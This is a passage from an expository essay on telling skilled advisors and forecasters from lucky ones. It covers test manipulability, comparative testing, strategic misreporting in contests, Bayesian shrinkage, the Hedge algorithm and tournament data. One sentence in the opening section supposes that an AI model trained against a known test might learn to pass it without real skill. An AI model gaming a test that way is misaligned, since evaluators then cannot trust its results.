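According to Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Sandroni showed in 2003 that an ignorant expert can pass a much wider class of tests. His theorem covers tests with a fixed amount of data that use only the forecasts actually made and are unlikely to reject the truth. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* removes the limit on data. An ignorant expert can pass with high probability, whatever happens, if

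- the test is unlikely to reject an expert who states the true probabilities, whatever those are;
- the test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way;
- the expert knows the test, or at least the odds with which the client will choose each possible test.

The proof treats the test as a game between the expert and Nature. An expert who knew how Nature would generate the outcomes could pass with high probability by announcing the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, then implies that a single random strategy does almost as well whatever Nature does, so the expert can use it without knowing how the outcomes will be generated. An AI model trained to pass a known test might learn such a strategy without anyone intending it.

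The second condition matters because an expert could also say what they would forecast after events that never happen. "If it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after" is useful for testing even if tomorrow is dry. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that uses a complete theory, including these conditional forecasts, and that an ignorant expert cannot be sure of passing. But *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* proves that even then, an ignorant expert can choose any number of periods in advance and probably avoid failing the test for that long. A client with a limited record can't rule out that the expert chose more periods than the record covers.

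These theorems are less damaging in practice than they seem. They prove that a strategy exists, but finding it may take more computing power than the expert has. They also assume that the client wants to accept every informed expert, including one who correctly reports that events are unpredictable. The earlier tests against a coin flip avoid the problem because they don't try to accept every informed expert. If the events are fair coin flips, an expert who knows this has no edge and will usually fail the test, but that does the client little harm.

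A client with prior beliefs about how the events arise can also do better. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, considers a client who updates such beliefs as outcomes arrive. Under general conditions on the initial beliefs, comparing the expert's forecasts with the client's own separates informed from ignorant experts with high probability, as judged by those initial beliefs. The test rejects informed experts when the client quickly learns the true probabilities alone, but such a client has little need for an expert.

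### Testing experts against each other

The result changes if one of two experts knows the true probabilities. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the uninformed expert gave to everything that happened, divided by the probability that the informed expert gave. Its average is at most 1 whatever strategy the uninformed expert uses, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20. If the two sets of forecasts differ enough, the ratio will also fall toward zero, which shows who is informed.

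In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use this reasoning to show that a simple test can identify the informed expert within a fixed time, though that time may be long. If the informed expert correctly gives every event a 60 percent chance and the other expert says 50 percent, it takes about 150 independent events on average to reach 20-to-1 evidence, the same as for an advisor who is right 60 percent of the time.

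*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If expert A gives a 70 percent chance of rain and expert B gives 50 percent on the same days, the share of those days with rain can match only one of them. An informed expert passes in the long run whatever the others say. Ignorant experts fail except in a set of possible worlds that is small in a technical sense that doesn't translate into a probability.

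Both methods are most useful when at least one expert is informed. If neither is, a likelihood comparison will still favour one of them, and the client may mistake the better of two poor forecasters for an expert. Feinberg and Stewart show that several ignorant experts can't all manipulate a modified version of their test, but that version also fails some informed experts.

Comparing experts can also give one of them a reason to withhold information. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2021) models two experts who care about their reputations. If they start with equal reputations, there is an equilibrium in which both report honestly. If one starts ahead, she may ignore or even contradict her own information so that the client learns less from the comparison. A client who tells the experts which of them is ahead may therefore get worse advice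 from the leader.

### Choosing easy questions

Advisors can improve their scores by choosing what to forecast. Suppose 50 questions each have a 95 percent chance of a "yes" and another 50 are even bets. An advisor who knows only these base rates gets an average Brier score of 0.15 by answering everything, and 0.05 by answering only the first group.

The client can prevent this by assigning the questions, or by recording a benchmark forecast for each one and measuring the advisor's edge over it. In the example, the base rate is the natural benchmark, and both ways of choosing questions give an edge of zero. If the client also counts every skipped question as an edge of zero and divides by the full number of questions, skipping a hard one raises the average only if the advisor would have done worse than the benchmark on it. The benchmark and the advisor need the same deadline, because an advisor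 who answers after important news will beat an old benchmark without any skill.

Advisors can also favour recommendations whose failure nobody will see. If a board follows advice not to buy a company, it never learns how the purchase would have turned out. The board can ask for a forecast of something it will observe either way, such as the company's revenue in two years. The forecast tests part of the advisor's reasoning, though it won't show whether the purchase would have succeeded.

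### Vague advice

Vague wording lets an advisor choose an interpretation after the event. Suppose an advisor says a coup "could well happen", which might mean 30 percent or 70 percent. If the coup happens, the advisor claims to have meant 70 percent, and if it doesn't, 30 percent. The Brier score is 0.09 either way. On events with an even chance of happening, someone who knew the true probability would score 0.25, which is worse.

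The remedy is to write down, before the event, a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. An advisor may reasonably object that they need to watch events for a while before making a precise forecast. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test that allows for this by requiring the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely. If the expert's theory belongs to a class that observers can learn from data, as standard statistical models do, informed experts pass the test and ignorant ones cannot manipulate it.

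Forecasts can also be well calibrated but uninformative. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who alternates between 100 and 0 percent and is always right. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a perfect 0, because the Brier score also measures how well forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. Clients who check only calibration will reward advisors for never committing themselves.

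### Misreporting to win a contest

The Brier score encourages honesty when an advisor wants the best average score, but in a winner-take-all contest, a dishonest forecast may give the advisor a better chance of finishing first. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this incentive affects both weak and strong forecasters.

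Weak forecasters in a contest have a reason to exaggerate, because extreme forecasts make their scores more variable and improve their chance of winning by luck. If the contest has only one question, the better forecaster may exaggerate too. Suppose one contestant knows that an event has a 30 percent chance and the other has no idea how likely it is. In equilibrium, neither reports a true belief. The informed contestant says 0 percent, the other says 0 or 100 percent at random, and the informed contestant wins 60 percent of the time.

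Over many questions, a contestant who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, to hedge. Suppose the informed contestant faces 50 independent events, each with a true probability of 30 percent, and a rival always forecasts 50 percent. Reporting 30 percent wins if fewer than 20 events happen and ties at 20. Reporting 40 percent wins if 22 or fewer happen. Hedging worsens the expected score but raises the chance of winning from about 93 to 99 percent, because it gives up part of a large lead to reduce the risk of losing all of it.

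The rival might respond, but Monroe and colleagues prove that in a similar setting no equilibrium is even roughly honest, however many events there are. This contradicts the common belief, which Aldous shared, that honesty is best in a long enough contest. However, they find that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are closely matched and sufficiently uncertain about each other's forecasts. With several strong contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, so Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return. Some winners of real contests have reported more extreme probabilities than they believed.

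Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, so that fewer know they are far ahead or behind. They also discuss choosing the winner partly at random, with better scores giving better odds. This can make honest or nearly honest forecasts the best strategy, but the added randomness means the contest needs more questions to find a good forecaster. A client who doesn't need a single winner can avoid the problem by paying each advisor according to their own Brier score.

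## Estimating skill with Bayesian methods

A significance test gives the chance that a guesser would produce a record at least as good as the one observed. But a client usually wants to know how likely this advisor is to have skill, or how much skill to expect. The client can calculate both with Bayes' rule, but only after stating a prior, which is what the client believes about the advisor's skill before seeing the record.

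### Two types of advisor

Suppose one advisor in ten is right 70 percent of the time and the rest guess. In a pool of 1,000, about 23 of the 100 skilled advisors will get exactly eight calls right out of ten, and so will about 40 of the 900 guessers. An advisor with that record therefore has a 23 in 63 chance of being skilled, or 37 percent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

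Before the record is considered, the odds that the advisor is skilled are 1 to 9. Eight correct calls and two wrong ones give a likelihood ratio of 1.4^8 × 0.6^2 = 5.3, so the odds become 5.3 to 9, again a 37 percent chance of skill. Nine correct calls out of ten give a ratio of 12.4 and raise the chance to 58 percent, and ten out of ten raise it to only 76 percent.

These chances depend heavily on how common skill is:

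| Share of advisors who are skilled | Chance of skill after 8 of 10 | Chance of skill after 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 37% | 58% |
| 50% | 84% | 93% |

These figures need no correction for the number of records the client examined. An advisor with nine out of ten has a 58 percent chance of being skilled whether the client examined only that record or picked it as the best of 100, because other advisors' luck doesn't affect this one's and the prior already accounts for the guessers in the pool. But the prior has to be right for that pool. A client who assumes that one advisor in ten is skilled when the true share is one in a hundred will still overestimate the chance that the chosen advisor is skilled.

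### How much weight a record deserves

Most advisors differ by degree and don't fall into two types. Let μ be the average success rate in the population of advisors, τ² the variance of true success rates across advisors, and σ² the variance of the noise in one decision. Over n independent decisions, the variance of an advisor's observed rate is τ² + σ²/n, and its covariance with the true rate is τ², because the noise is unrelated to skill. The best straight-line prediction of the true rate from the observed one has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance:

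weight on the record = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

The estimate of skill is then

weight × observed rate + (1 − weight) × μ

Moving the estimate toward the population average in this way is called shrinkage. The constant k is the number of decisions at which the record and the average count equally, and it depends only on how large luck is relative to the differences between advisors. If F is the share of variation that Martin and colleagues attribute to luck, k is F/(1 − F). For battles in the army where half the generals win 60 percent and half win 40 percent, F is 0.96 and k is 24. If a general has won five straight battles, that record gets a weight of 5/29, or 17 percent, and the general's estimated success rate is 58.6 percent.

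*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) explains that the formula gives the exact Bayesian estimate if skill and noise both follow normal distributions. If they don't, it is still the best estimate that is a linear function of the record. The exact answer for the general is 57.7 percent, so the formula comes close. The error is larger when skill is concentrated in a few advisors. In the pool with one skilled advisor in ten, a record of nine out of ten gives an estimate of 56.9 percent by the formula and 61.6 percent by Bayes' rule applied to the two types of advisor.

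### Eight out of ten, again

For right-or-wrong calls, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a success rate between 0 and 1. It works like an imaginary earlier record of a successes and b failures, to which the client adds the real one. If advisors average 55 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the size of the imaginary record is

k = a + b = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1 = 0.2475/0.0025 − 1 = 98

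Of these 98 imaginary calls, 53.9 are correct. After eight out of ten real ones, the estimate is

(53.9 + 8) / (98 + 10) = 57.3 percent

The record was 25 points above average, but it raises the estimate by only 2.3 points. The client's uncertainty about the advisor also barely falls, from a standard deviation of 5 points to 4.7. If the advisor keeps up the same success rate, the estimate will reach 67.6 percent after 100 decisions and 75.1 percent after 400.

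With this prior, about 84 percent of advisors beat a coin flip. The probability that this advisor does rises to about 94 percent once the client takes the record into account, so most of the client's confidence comes from the prior about advisors in general.

If outcomes are correlated, the n in the formula should be the effective sample size, which can't exceed 5 at a correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, the weight on a record stays below 5/103, or about 5 percent, no matter how many decisions it includes.

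### Where the prior comes from

Clients can estimate the prior from the records of a group of advisors, a method called empirical Bayes. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, describes it in three steps:

1. calculate each advisor's observed success rate and its standard error;
2. estimate the average and spread of true success rates in the group;
3. use those as the prior, and shrink each advisor's record accordingly.

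The second step has to remove the effect of luck from the spread of the records. In the earlier group of 200 advisors with 20 calls each, half of them right 60 percent of the time and half 40 percent, the observed success rates have a variance of about 0.022. Luck contributes 0.24/20 = 0.012 of this. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which matches the true spread of skill in the group.

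Hull and Kolesár apply the method to schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, and estimate how much each school raises its pupils' test scores, separately for each grade. Across 172 elementary school grades, the raw estimates have a standard deviation of 0.121, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores. Removing the noise reduces it to 0.109. The average weight on a school's own record is 0.81, and they estimate that shrinkage cuts the average squared error by 24 percent. The weight is much higher than the 0.09 for an advisor with ten decisions because a grade has about 85 pupils.

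Shrunken estimates understate how much schools or advisors differ, because shrinkage pulls every estimate toward the average. In the same data, their standard deviation is 0.097, below the 0.109 estimated for the true effects. The estimated spread of skill is a better guide for a client who wants to know whether the choice of advisor matters much.

The basic method also assumes that skill is unrelated to the length of the record. Clients tend to drop advisors who start badly, so short records may belong mostly to weaker advisors. Shrinking their estimates toward the overall average would then overstate their skill. Hull and Kolesár found a similar pattern in middle schools, where low performers had noisier estimates. One solution is to let the prior average depend on the length of the record.

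### When there are few advisors to learn from

A board with 20 advisors, each with ten scored decisions, can't estimate the spread of skill at all well. Walters gives a formula for the standard error of the estimated skill variance. If all J advisors have equally long records, it simplifies to

√(2/J) × (τ² + σ²/n)

With the beta prior above, the true variance in skill is 0.0025, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.0085, more than three times as large. The estimate is negative when the records happen to differ less than would be expected from luck alone, which occurs more than four times in ten. A client who then sets the variance to zero gives no weight to anyone's record and rates all 20 advisors the same. If the variance estimate is instead one standard error too high, an advisor with a record of eight out of ten gets a skill estimate of 63 percent instead of 57.

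Reducing the standard error to half the true variance would take about 930 advisors with ten decisions each, or about 31 with 100 decisions each. The longer records require about a third as many decisions in total because they contain less noise to subtract.

A full hierarchical model handles a small group better. It also treats the average and spread of skill as uncertain, gives them priors, and averages over their plausible values. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017) chose this approach for investment funds in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, partly because it rules out negative variances. However, 20 short records provide little information about the spread, so the answer will depend heavily on the client's prior for it. Scored decisions of other kinds can add some evidence about each advisor.

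### Does a prior reward reputation?

The most common objection to priors is that using them means judging people by the group they belong to. Suppose former ministers who become advisors are right 60 percent of the time on average and newcomers 52 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group. After ten decisions, a newcomer who got eight right has an estimated success rate of 54.6 percent, compared with 54.3 percent for a former minister who got none right. A newcomer whose true rate is 70 percent will need about 80 decisions, on average, before the estimate reaches the 60 percent that a former minister starts with.

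Part of the reply to this objection is that ignoring the prior is also an assumption. Using the raw record alone means setting k to zero, which assumes that luck is negligible compared with the differences between advisors. Few people who object to priors would conclude from two correct calls out of ten that an advisor will be right 20 percent of the time in the future.

A prior can also be measured. Walters stresses that the distribution estimated by empirical Bayes describes how the members of a group really vary, and is not an opinion about them. By that standard, the former ministers' 60 percent is legitimate only if it comes from scored decisions, not from fame. If an advisor became famous for the same ten decisions that the client is now scoring, using fame in the prior counts those decisions twice. An extreme record should also make the client doubt the prior. An advisor who is right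 60 percent of the time gets ten out of ten wrong only about once in 10,000 sets of ten decisions, so the former minister in the example probably doesn't belong in the group, or the group varies more than the client thought.

Measurement doesn't settle which group to use. The same person may be a former minister, an economist and a first-time advisor, and each group has its own average. Walters argues that shrinkage makes sense only when the total error across the group is what matters. A board choosing among 20 advisors on similar questions cares about that total. A theorem by James and Stein doesn't remove the need to choose a suitable group, because it concerns only the total. If a client has three or more records that are equally noisy, with normally distributed noise, shrinking them toward any fixed number by an amount calculated from the data lowers the expected total squared error,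 whatever the true values are. Herbert Robbins, who pioneered empirical Bayes, considered pooling observations on a butterfly, an oyster and the temperature of a star, where nobody would care about the total error.

Walters notes that the raw record may be the better estimate for an individual advisor, because shrinkage is unfair to those who really are exceptional. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage increases the expected error for anyone whose true skill is more than √(2 + k/n) standard deviations from the average. With k at 98 and ten decisions, the threshold is 3.4 standard deviations, or a true success rate above roughly 70 percent or below roughly 40 percent. Very few advisors fall outside that range, but those above it are the ones a client would most like to find.

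I don't think accuracy alone answers the complaint about group membership. A client who decides it is wrong to hold newcomers' backgrounds against them may use one prior for everybody and accept somewhat worse estimates.

 

Whatever the client decides, it helps to report the result under several priors. This table keeps the average at 55 percent and changes only the spread of skill:

| Standard deviation of skill | k | Estimate after 8 of 10 | Estimate after 40 of 50 |
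|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 618 | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| 5 points | 98 | 57.3% | 63.4% |
| 10 points | 24 | 62.4% | 71.9% |

If the alternative is an average advisor, the one with eight out of ten is the better choice under all three priors. If the alternative is a rival with a well-established rate of 60 percent, the choice depends on the prior, and ten decisions are too few to settle it. After 40 out of 50, the rival remains the better choice only under the narrowest prior. To compare two stated levels of skill, the client can also publish the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own priors.

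### Proof and choice

A client who has to hire someone doesn't need proof that the chosen advisor is better. Suppose advisor A was right on six of ten calls and advisor B on five. With the beta prior, their estimated rates are 55.5 and 54.5 percent, and the chance that A is better is only about 55 percent. If they cost the same and each correct call is worth the same, the client should still pick A. A client who waits for a statistically significant difference will have to choose in the meantime on some other basis, such as who already has the job.

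An advisor can have a higher estimate, or posterior mean, than another whose raw record is better or more statistically significant. Four out of four gives an estimate of 56.8 percent, while 60 out of 80 gives 64.0 percent. An advisor who is right on 560 of 1,000 calls has almost certainly beaten a coin flip, with a p-value below 0.0001, but the estimate is only 55.9 percent. Eight out of ten isn't significant at the 5 percent level, yet its estimate is 57.3 percent. The advisor with eight out of ten is therefore the better choice for the next decision, even though the longer record is stronger evidence of skill.

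The same kind of reasoning applies when a client hires several people from a large group. *Ranking and Selection as Compound Decisions* (2023) treats the selections as one joint problem, so the client can use information about the whole group to improve each choice.

Proof matters more when the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. If p is the chance that an advisor is skilled, hiring is worthwhile when

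p × gain from a skilled advisor > (1 − p) × loss from an unskilled one

At 37 percent, the gain has to be at least 1.7 times the loss. A client about to sign a ten-year contract, or put an advisor in charge of a decision that can't be undone, may face a loss many times the gain and should demand much stronger evidence.

### When more testing is worth it

The value of a test depends on how many decisions the client will make afterwards. Suppose the current advisor is right 55 percent of the time, and the client can try out a new one from the population with the beta prior. The new advisor's estimate also starts at 55 percent. After n test decisions it will have moved up or down, with a standard deviation of τ × √weight. The client switches only if it has moved up, so the expected gain per later decision is about

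0.4 × τ × √(n/(n + k))

| Test decisions | Gain per later decision | Extra successes in 50 later decisions | Extra successes in 1,000 later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 points | 0.3 | 6 |
| 50 | 1.2 points | 0.6 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 0.7 | 14 |
| No limit | 2.0 points | 1.0 | 20 |

The first ten test decisions provide almost a third of the possible gain, though they are far too few to prove anything. Whether to continue testing depends on the stakes. With 1,000 decisions to come and a million dollars at stake in each, going from 10 to 100 tests is worth about $8 million, or $90,000 per additional test. With only 50 decisions to come, it is worth less than $5,000 per additional test. Strategic clients usually face a number of decisions closer to 50, though each may be worth far more than a million dollars.

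Sometimes the only way to test an advisor is to follow the advice. Suppose one advisor is known to be right 57 percent of the time, and another's accuracy is estimated at 56 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The first is the better choice for a single decision. Following the second for 100 decisions loses one success on average, but the chance of discovering that the second is better adds about one success per 100 decisions after that. The trial is therefore worthwhile for a client with several hundred decisions ahead, but not for one with 20.

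### Weighting advisors without a prior on skill

A client can also follow several advisors at once and shift weight toward those who have done well. The best-known method is the Hedge algorithm, which Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduce with a gambler who divides his stakes among his friends. He wants to win nearly as much as if he had bet everything with the luckiest of them. For right-or-wrong advice, the client

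1. gives all N advisors equal weight;
2. follows one of them at random on each decision, with chances equal to their weights;
3. multiplies the weight of every advisor who was wrong by e^(−η), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The learning rate η determines how quickly the client reduces the weight of an advisor who makes mistakes. For T decisions, *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the rate √(8 ln N / T), where N is the number of advisors. With five advisors and ten decisions, η is 1.13, so each mistake cuts an advisor's weight by about two-thirds relative to an advisor who was right. If the five make 2, 4, 5, 5 and 6 mistakes, the first has 85 percent of the weight at the end.

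This reaction to ten decisions is much stronger than the beta prior would justify. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes the updating as a form of Bayes' rule, with the starting weights as the prior. At a rate of 1.13, the client updates as if exactly one of the five advisors were right 76 percent of the time and the others' advice added nothing. Over 100 decisions, the rate falls to 0.36 and the implied accuracy falls to 59 percent.

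Nobody has to believe that assumption, because the method comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on it. The expected shortfall compared with the best advisor in hindsight, called the regret, is at most

√((T ln N)/2)

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) analyses guarantees of this kind without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. The guarantees hold even if a single shock determines every outcome, or if advisors get better or worse over time. A Bayesian estimate can be badly wrong in those conditions if the client hasn't modelled them.

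For short records the guarantee is weak. With five advisors and ten decisions, it allows the client to fall short of the best advisor by √(10 × 1.61/2), or 2.8 decisions. If the best advisor gets eight right, the client can count on only 5.2 on average, about the same as flipping a coin. The maximum shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so it shrinks as a share of them. It is 9 in 100 decisions and 28 in 1,000, and it takes about 8,000 decisions to bring it down to 1 in 100. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, prove that the limit is tight for this algorithm, so a better proof won't improve the guarantee much.

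A small regret isn't evidence that anyone has skill. The best of five guessers gets 6.8 out of ten right on average, and a client who follows any mixture of them averages 5. The regret of 1.8 comes entirely from the winner's luck.

If one advisor is better than the rest, a version of Hedge whose learning rate falls over time does much better in the long run. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) studies the case where rounds are independent and the best of N advisors leads every other by an average of at least Δ per decision. Noise dominates for roughly the first ln N/Δ² decisions. After that, Hedge gives the best advisor most of the weight, and the total shortfall stops growing. For five advisors and a lead of ten percentage points, ln N/Δ² is 161, close to the 153 decisions needed to tell a 60 percent advisor from a coin flip. That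 figure ignores constant factors, and the proven limit on the total shortfall, about 314 decisions, is loose. With a fixed learning rate, the shortfall can keep growing even in this easy case.

Hedge also requires the client to score every advisor on every decision, including advisors whose advice the client didn't follow. The client can do this with forecasts. But if advisors recommend different strategies, the client sees only the outcome of the chosen one, and the best achievable guarantee grows with √(NT) instead of √(T ln N).

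A client who trusts one of the five advisors more can give that advisor half the starting weight and divide the rest equally among the other four. If the client also adjusts the learning rate to suit, the guaranteed maximum shortfall over ten decisions falls from 2.8 to 1.9 relative to the favourite, but rises to 3.7 relative to each of the others.

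## Pooling evidence across different kinds of decision

A board may see an advisor make only one merger recommendation every few years, but hundreds of smaller calls about prices, deadlines and sales. Those calls can add some evidence about the advisor's skill with mergers if people who are good at the smaller calls are usually good at merger advice too. How much evidence they add depends on how closely the two skills are related, which a client with few advisors can barely estimate.

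### General and specific skill

A hierarchical model can split an advisor's success rate in one domain, or kind of decision, into three parts:

success rate = average for the domain + general skill + specific skill

General skill is the same in every domain, while specific skill differs from one domain to the next. If general skill has variance G across advisors and specific skill has variance S, an advisor's skills in two domains have a correlation of

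r = G / (G + S)

At r = 1, the client can treat all decisions as one long record. At r = 0, success in one domain is no evidence of skill in the other. For values in between, the model gives the small decisions partial weight.

Suppose advisors average 55 percent in both domains with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that k, the number of decisions at which the record and the average count equally, is about 100. An advisor gets 650 of 1,000 small calls right, and r is 0.5. To estimate the advisor's success rate on large decisions, the client

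1. shrinks the small-call record, which was 10 points above average, by its weight of 1,000/1,100, leaving 9.1 points;
2. multiplies this by r, leaving 4.5 points;
3. adds the average for large decisions, which gives 59.5 percent;
4. uses 59.5 percent as the prior average for the advisor's large decisions.

If the advisor then gets eight out of ten large decisions right, the estimate rises to 61.0 percent. Without the small decisions, the same eight out of ten gave an estimate of 57.3 percent.

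### The ceiling on pooling

More small calls would improve the estimate only slightly. Suppose the client has so many that the advisor's skill at them is known exactly. Let τ² again be the variance of true success rates across advisors. The client's remaining uncertainty about skill at large decisions has variance

τ² × (1 − r²)

With n large decisions and no small ones, the remaining variance would be

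τ² × k/(n + k)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of large decisions that an unlimited record of small ones is worth:

n = k × r²/(1 − r²)

When k is 100, this is about 33 decisions at r = 0.5 and 178 at r = 0.8. For a limited record, the client multiplies both occurrences of r² by the weight on that record. The table assumes that k is 100 in both domains.

| Correlation between skills | Worth of 100 small decisions | Worth of 1,000 | Worth of an unlimited number |
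|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 29 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 139 | 178 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 279 | 426 |

A board that makes one such decision every two years would need 66 years to collect 33 of them. Yet 33 decisions don't establish much about the advisor, because they reduce the standard deviation of the client's uncertainty only from 5 points to 4.3.

Records from several domains can be worth more than records from one, because skills specific to each domain partly average out. If every pair of domains has a correlation of r, unlimited records in many other domains are together worth k × r/(1 − r) decisions in the new one. At r = 0.5 that is 100 decisions, compared with 33 from a single other domain, and five other domains are worth up to 71. A client who has already seen 1,000 calls about prices will therefore usually learn more by scoring the advisor on something else than by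 scoring another 1,000 of the same kind.

### How many advisors it takes to learn r

These results assume that the client knows r. To estimate it, the client needs advisors with records in both domains, and each advisor provides only one pair of skills to compare. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty in a correlation by converting it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(J − 3) for J advisors. The number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula.

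With ten advisors and an observed correlation of 0.5, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.38. Converted back to correlations, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86. Small decisions could therefore be worth anywhere from nothing to about 280 large ones. With the same observed correlation, it would take 16 advisors to exclude zero and about 220 to narrow the interval to about 0.1 on each side.

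Even this interval assumes that the client knows each advisor's true skill in both domains. Noise in the records pulls the observed correlation toward zero, on average to

r × √(weight on the small record × weight on the large record)

If each advisor has made 100 small decisions and ten large ones, the weights are 0.5 and 0.09, and a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as about 0.11. Detecting a correlation that weak with 80 percent power takes nearly 700 advisors. The client can correct for the noise by dividing the observed correlation by 0.21, but that also makes the interval nearly five times as wide.

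Peer scoring, which *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* discusses, can reduce this noise. But if some advisors follow the consensus in every domain, peer scores may make skills in different domains look more closely related than they are.

Selection can also hide a real correlation. If a board seeks advice on large decisions only from people with excellent records on small ones, those records will hardly differ, so they will seem to predict little about the quality of the advice. Similarly, Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that IQ would probably have a low correlation with accuracy in a tournament that admitted only people with IQs above 140.

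Fortunately, the client doesn't need to know r precisely to benefit from pooling. If the client assumes a positive correlation a when the true one is r, the average squared error with an unlimited small record is

τ² × (1 − 2ar + a²)

This is smaller than τ², the error from ignoring the small decisions, whenever a is less than twice r. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 therefore helps if the true correlation is above 0.15. It reduces the error by 21 percent if the true correlation is 0.5 and increases it by 9 percent if the true correlation is zero. Assuming 0.8 would reduce the error by 16 percent at a true correlation of 0.5 and increase it by 64 percent at zero, so a client with only ten advisors should probably assume a fairly low correlation.

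### Item response models and past accuracy

Forecasting tournaments provide much more data than boards do. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used data from two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In 2018, 326 volunteers made forecasts on some of 188 geopolitical questions, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election. In 2019, 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website each made forecasts on an average of 55 out of 398 questions.

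Forecasters answered different questions at different times, so a plain average of their scores would partly reflect which questions they chose and how long they waited. Item response models, which come from educational testing, adjust for this. In simplified form, the one in the study is

score = easiness of the question, given the time left + λ × ability + noise

For a yes-or-no question, the score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 50 percent scores 0, 84 percent scores 1 and 98 percent scores 2. The factor λ measures how well a question separates good forecasters from poor ones. If the noise is the same, the information a question provides about ability is proportional to λ², so one question with a λ of 2 provides as much information as 16 questions with a λ of 0.5.

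The researchers compared this model with two alternatives. One was a simpler hierarchical model, which adjusts for difficulty and timing but assumes that all questions separate forecasters equally well. The other was an average that adjusts only for difficulty. For each measure, they checked how closely forecasters' scores on questions that resolved early in the season agreed with their scores on questions that resolved late. They also used early questions to predict accuracy on later questions they had left out when fitting the models.

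| Measure of past accuracy | Early and late halves, 2018 | Early and late halves, 2019 | New questions, 2018 | New questions, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Item response model | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

All figures are correlations. Both models predicted new results better than the simple average, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant in either season. The hierarchical model ran in seconds, while the item response model could take an hour or more. For most clients, adjusting for difficulty and timing is probably enough.

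The 2019 figures also give a rough idea of k for this kind of forecasting. If each half of the season contains about 27 questions per forecaster and skill doesn't change, a correlation of 0.60 implies a k of about 18, much lower than the 100 assumed above for right-or-wrong strategic advice. One reason may be that stated probabilities contain more information than verdicts. Paid members of the public may also differ more in skill than professional advisors do.

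Before the first season, the volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Intelligence correlated with accuracy at about 0.2. Together with age, gender and education, the tests explained 14 percent of the differences between forecasters in 2018, and a shorter set explained 11 percent in 2019. In the formula for the ceiling, r² is the share of variance explained, so 11 percent is equivalent to k × 0.11/0.89 resolved questions, or about two when k is 18.

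The study's comparison over time fits this estimate. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. In 2018 the number of forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they updated, was at first the most useful part of past performance. Past accuracy became a better predictor than the number of forecasts only after about 40 questions. Adding the test results to a record of 60 or 150 questions made almost no difference to predictions of accuracy on new questions.

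### Finding good forecasters sooner

Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed ways to identify skilled forecasters and collected 89 correlations from 16 manuscripts. The median correlation with forecasting performance was 0.20, excluding measures of past accuracy. The studies differed too much to compare directly, so Atanasov and Himmelstein also tested many of the measures on the same 515 people from the Good Judgment Project. For measures based on forecasts, they randomly split each person's questions in two and used one half to predict accuracy on the other.

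The last column below converts the results into numbers of resolved questions. Each half contained about 21 questions per person, and a correlation of 0.74 between halves implies a k of about 8. The conversion corrects for noise in the accuracy scores, but it is rough because some people answered far more questions than others.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Worth in resolved questions |
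|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half | 0.74 | 21 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 | 7 |
| Making small updates | 0.45 | 3 |
| Updating often | 0.32 | 1 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 | 1 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 | 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0 |

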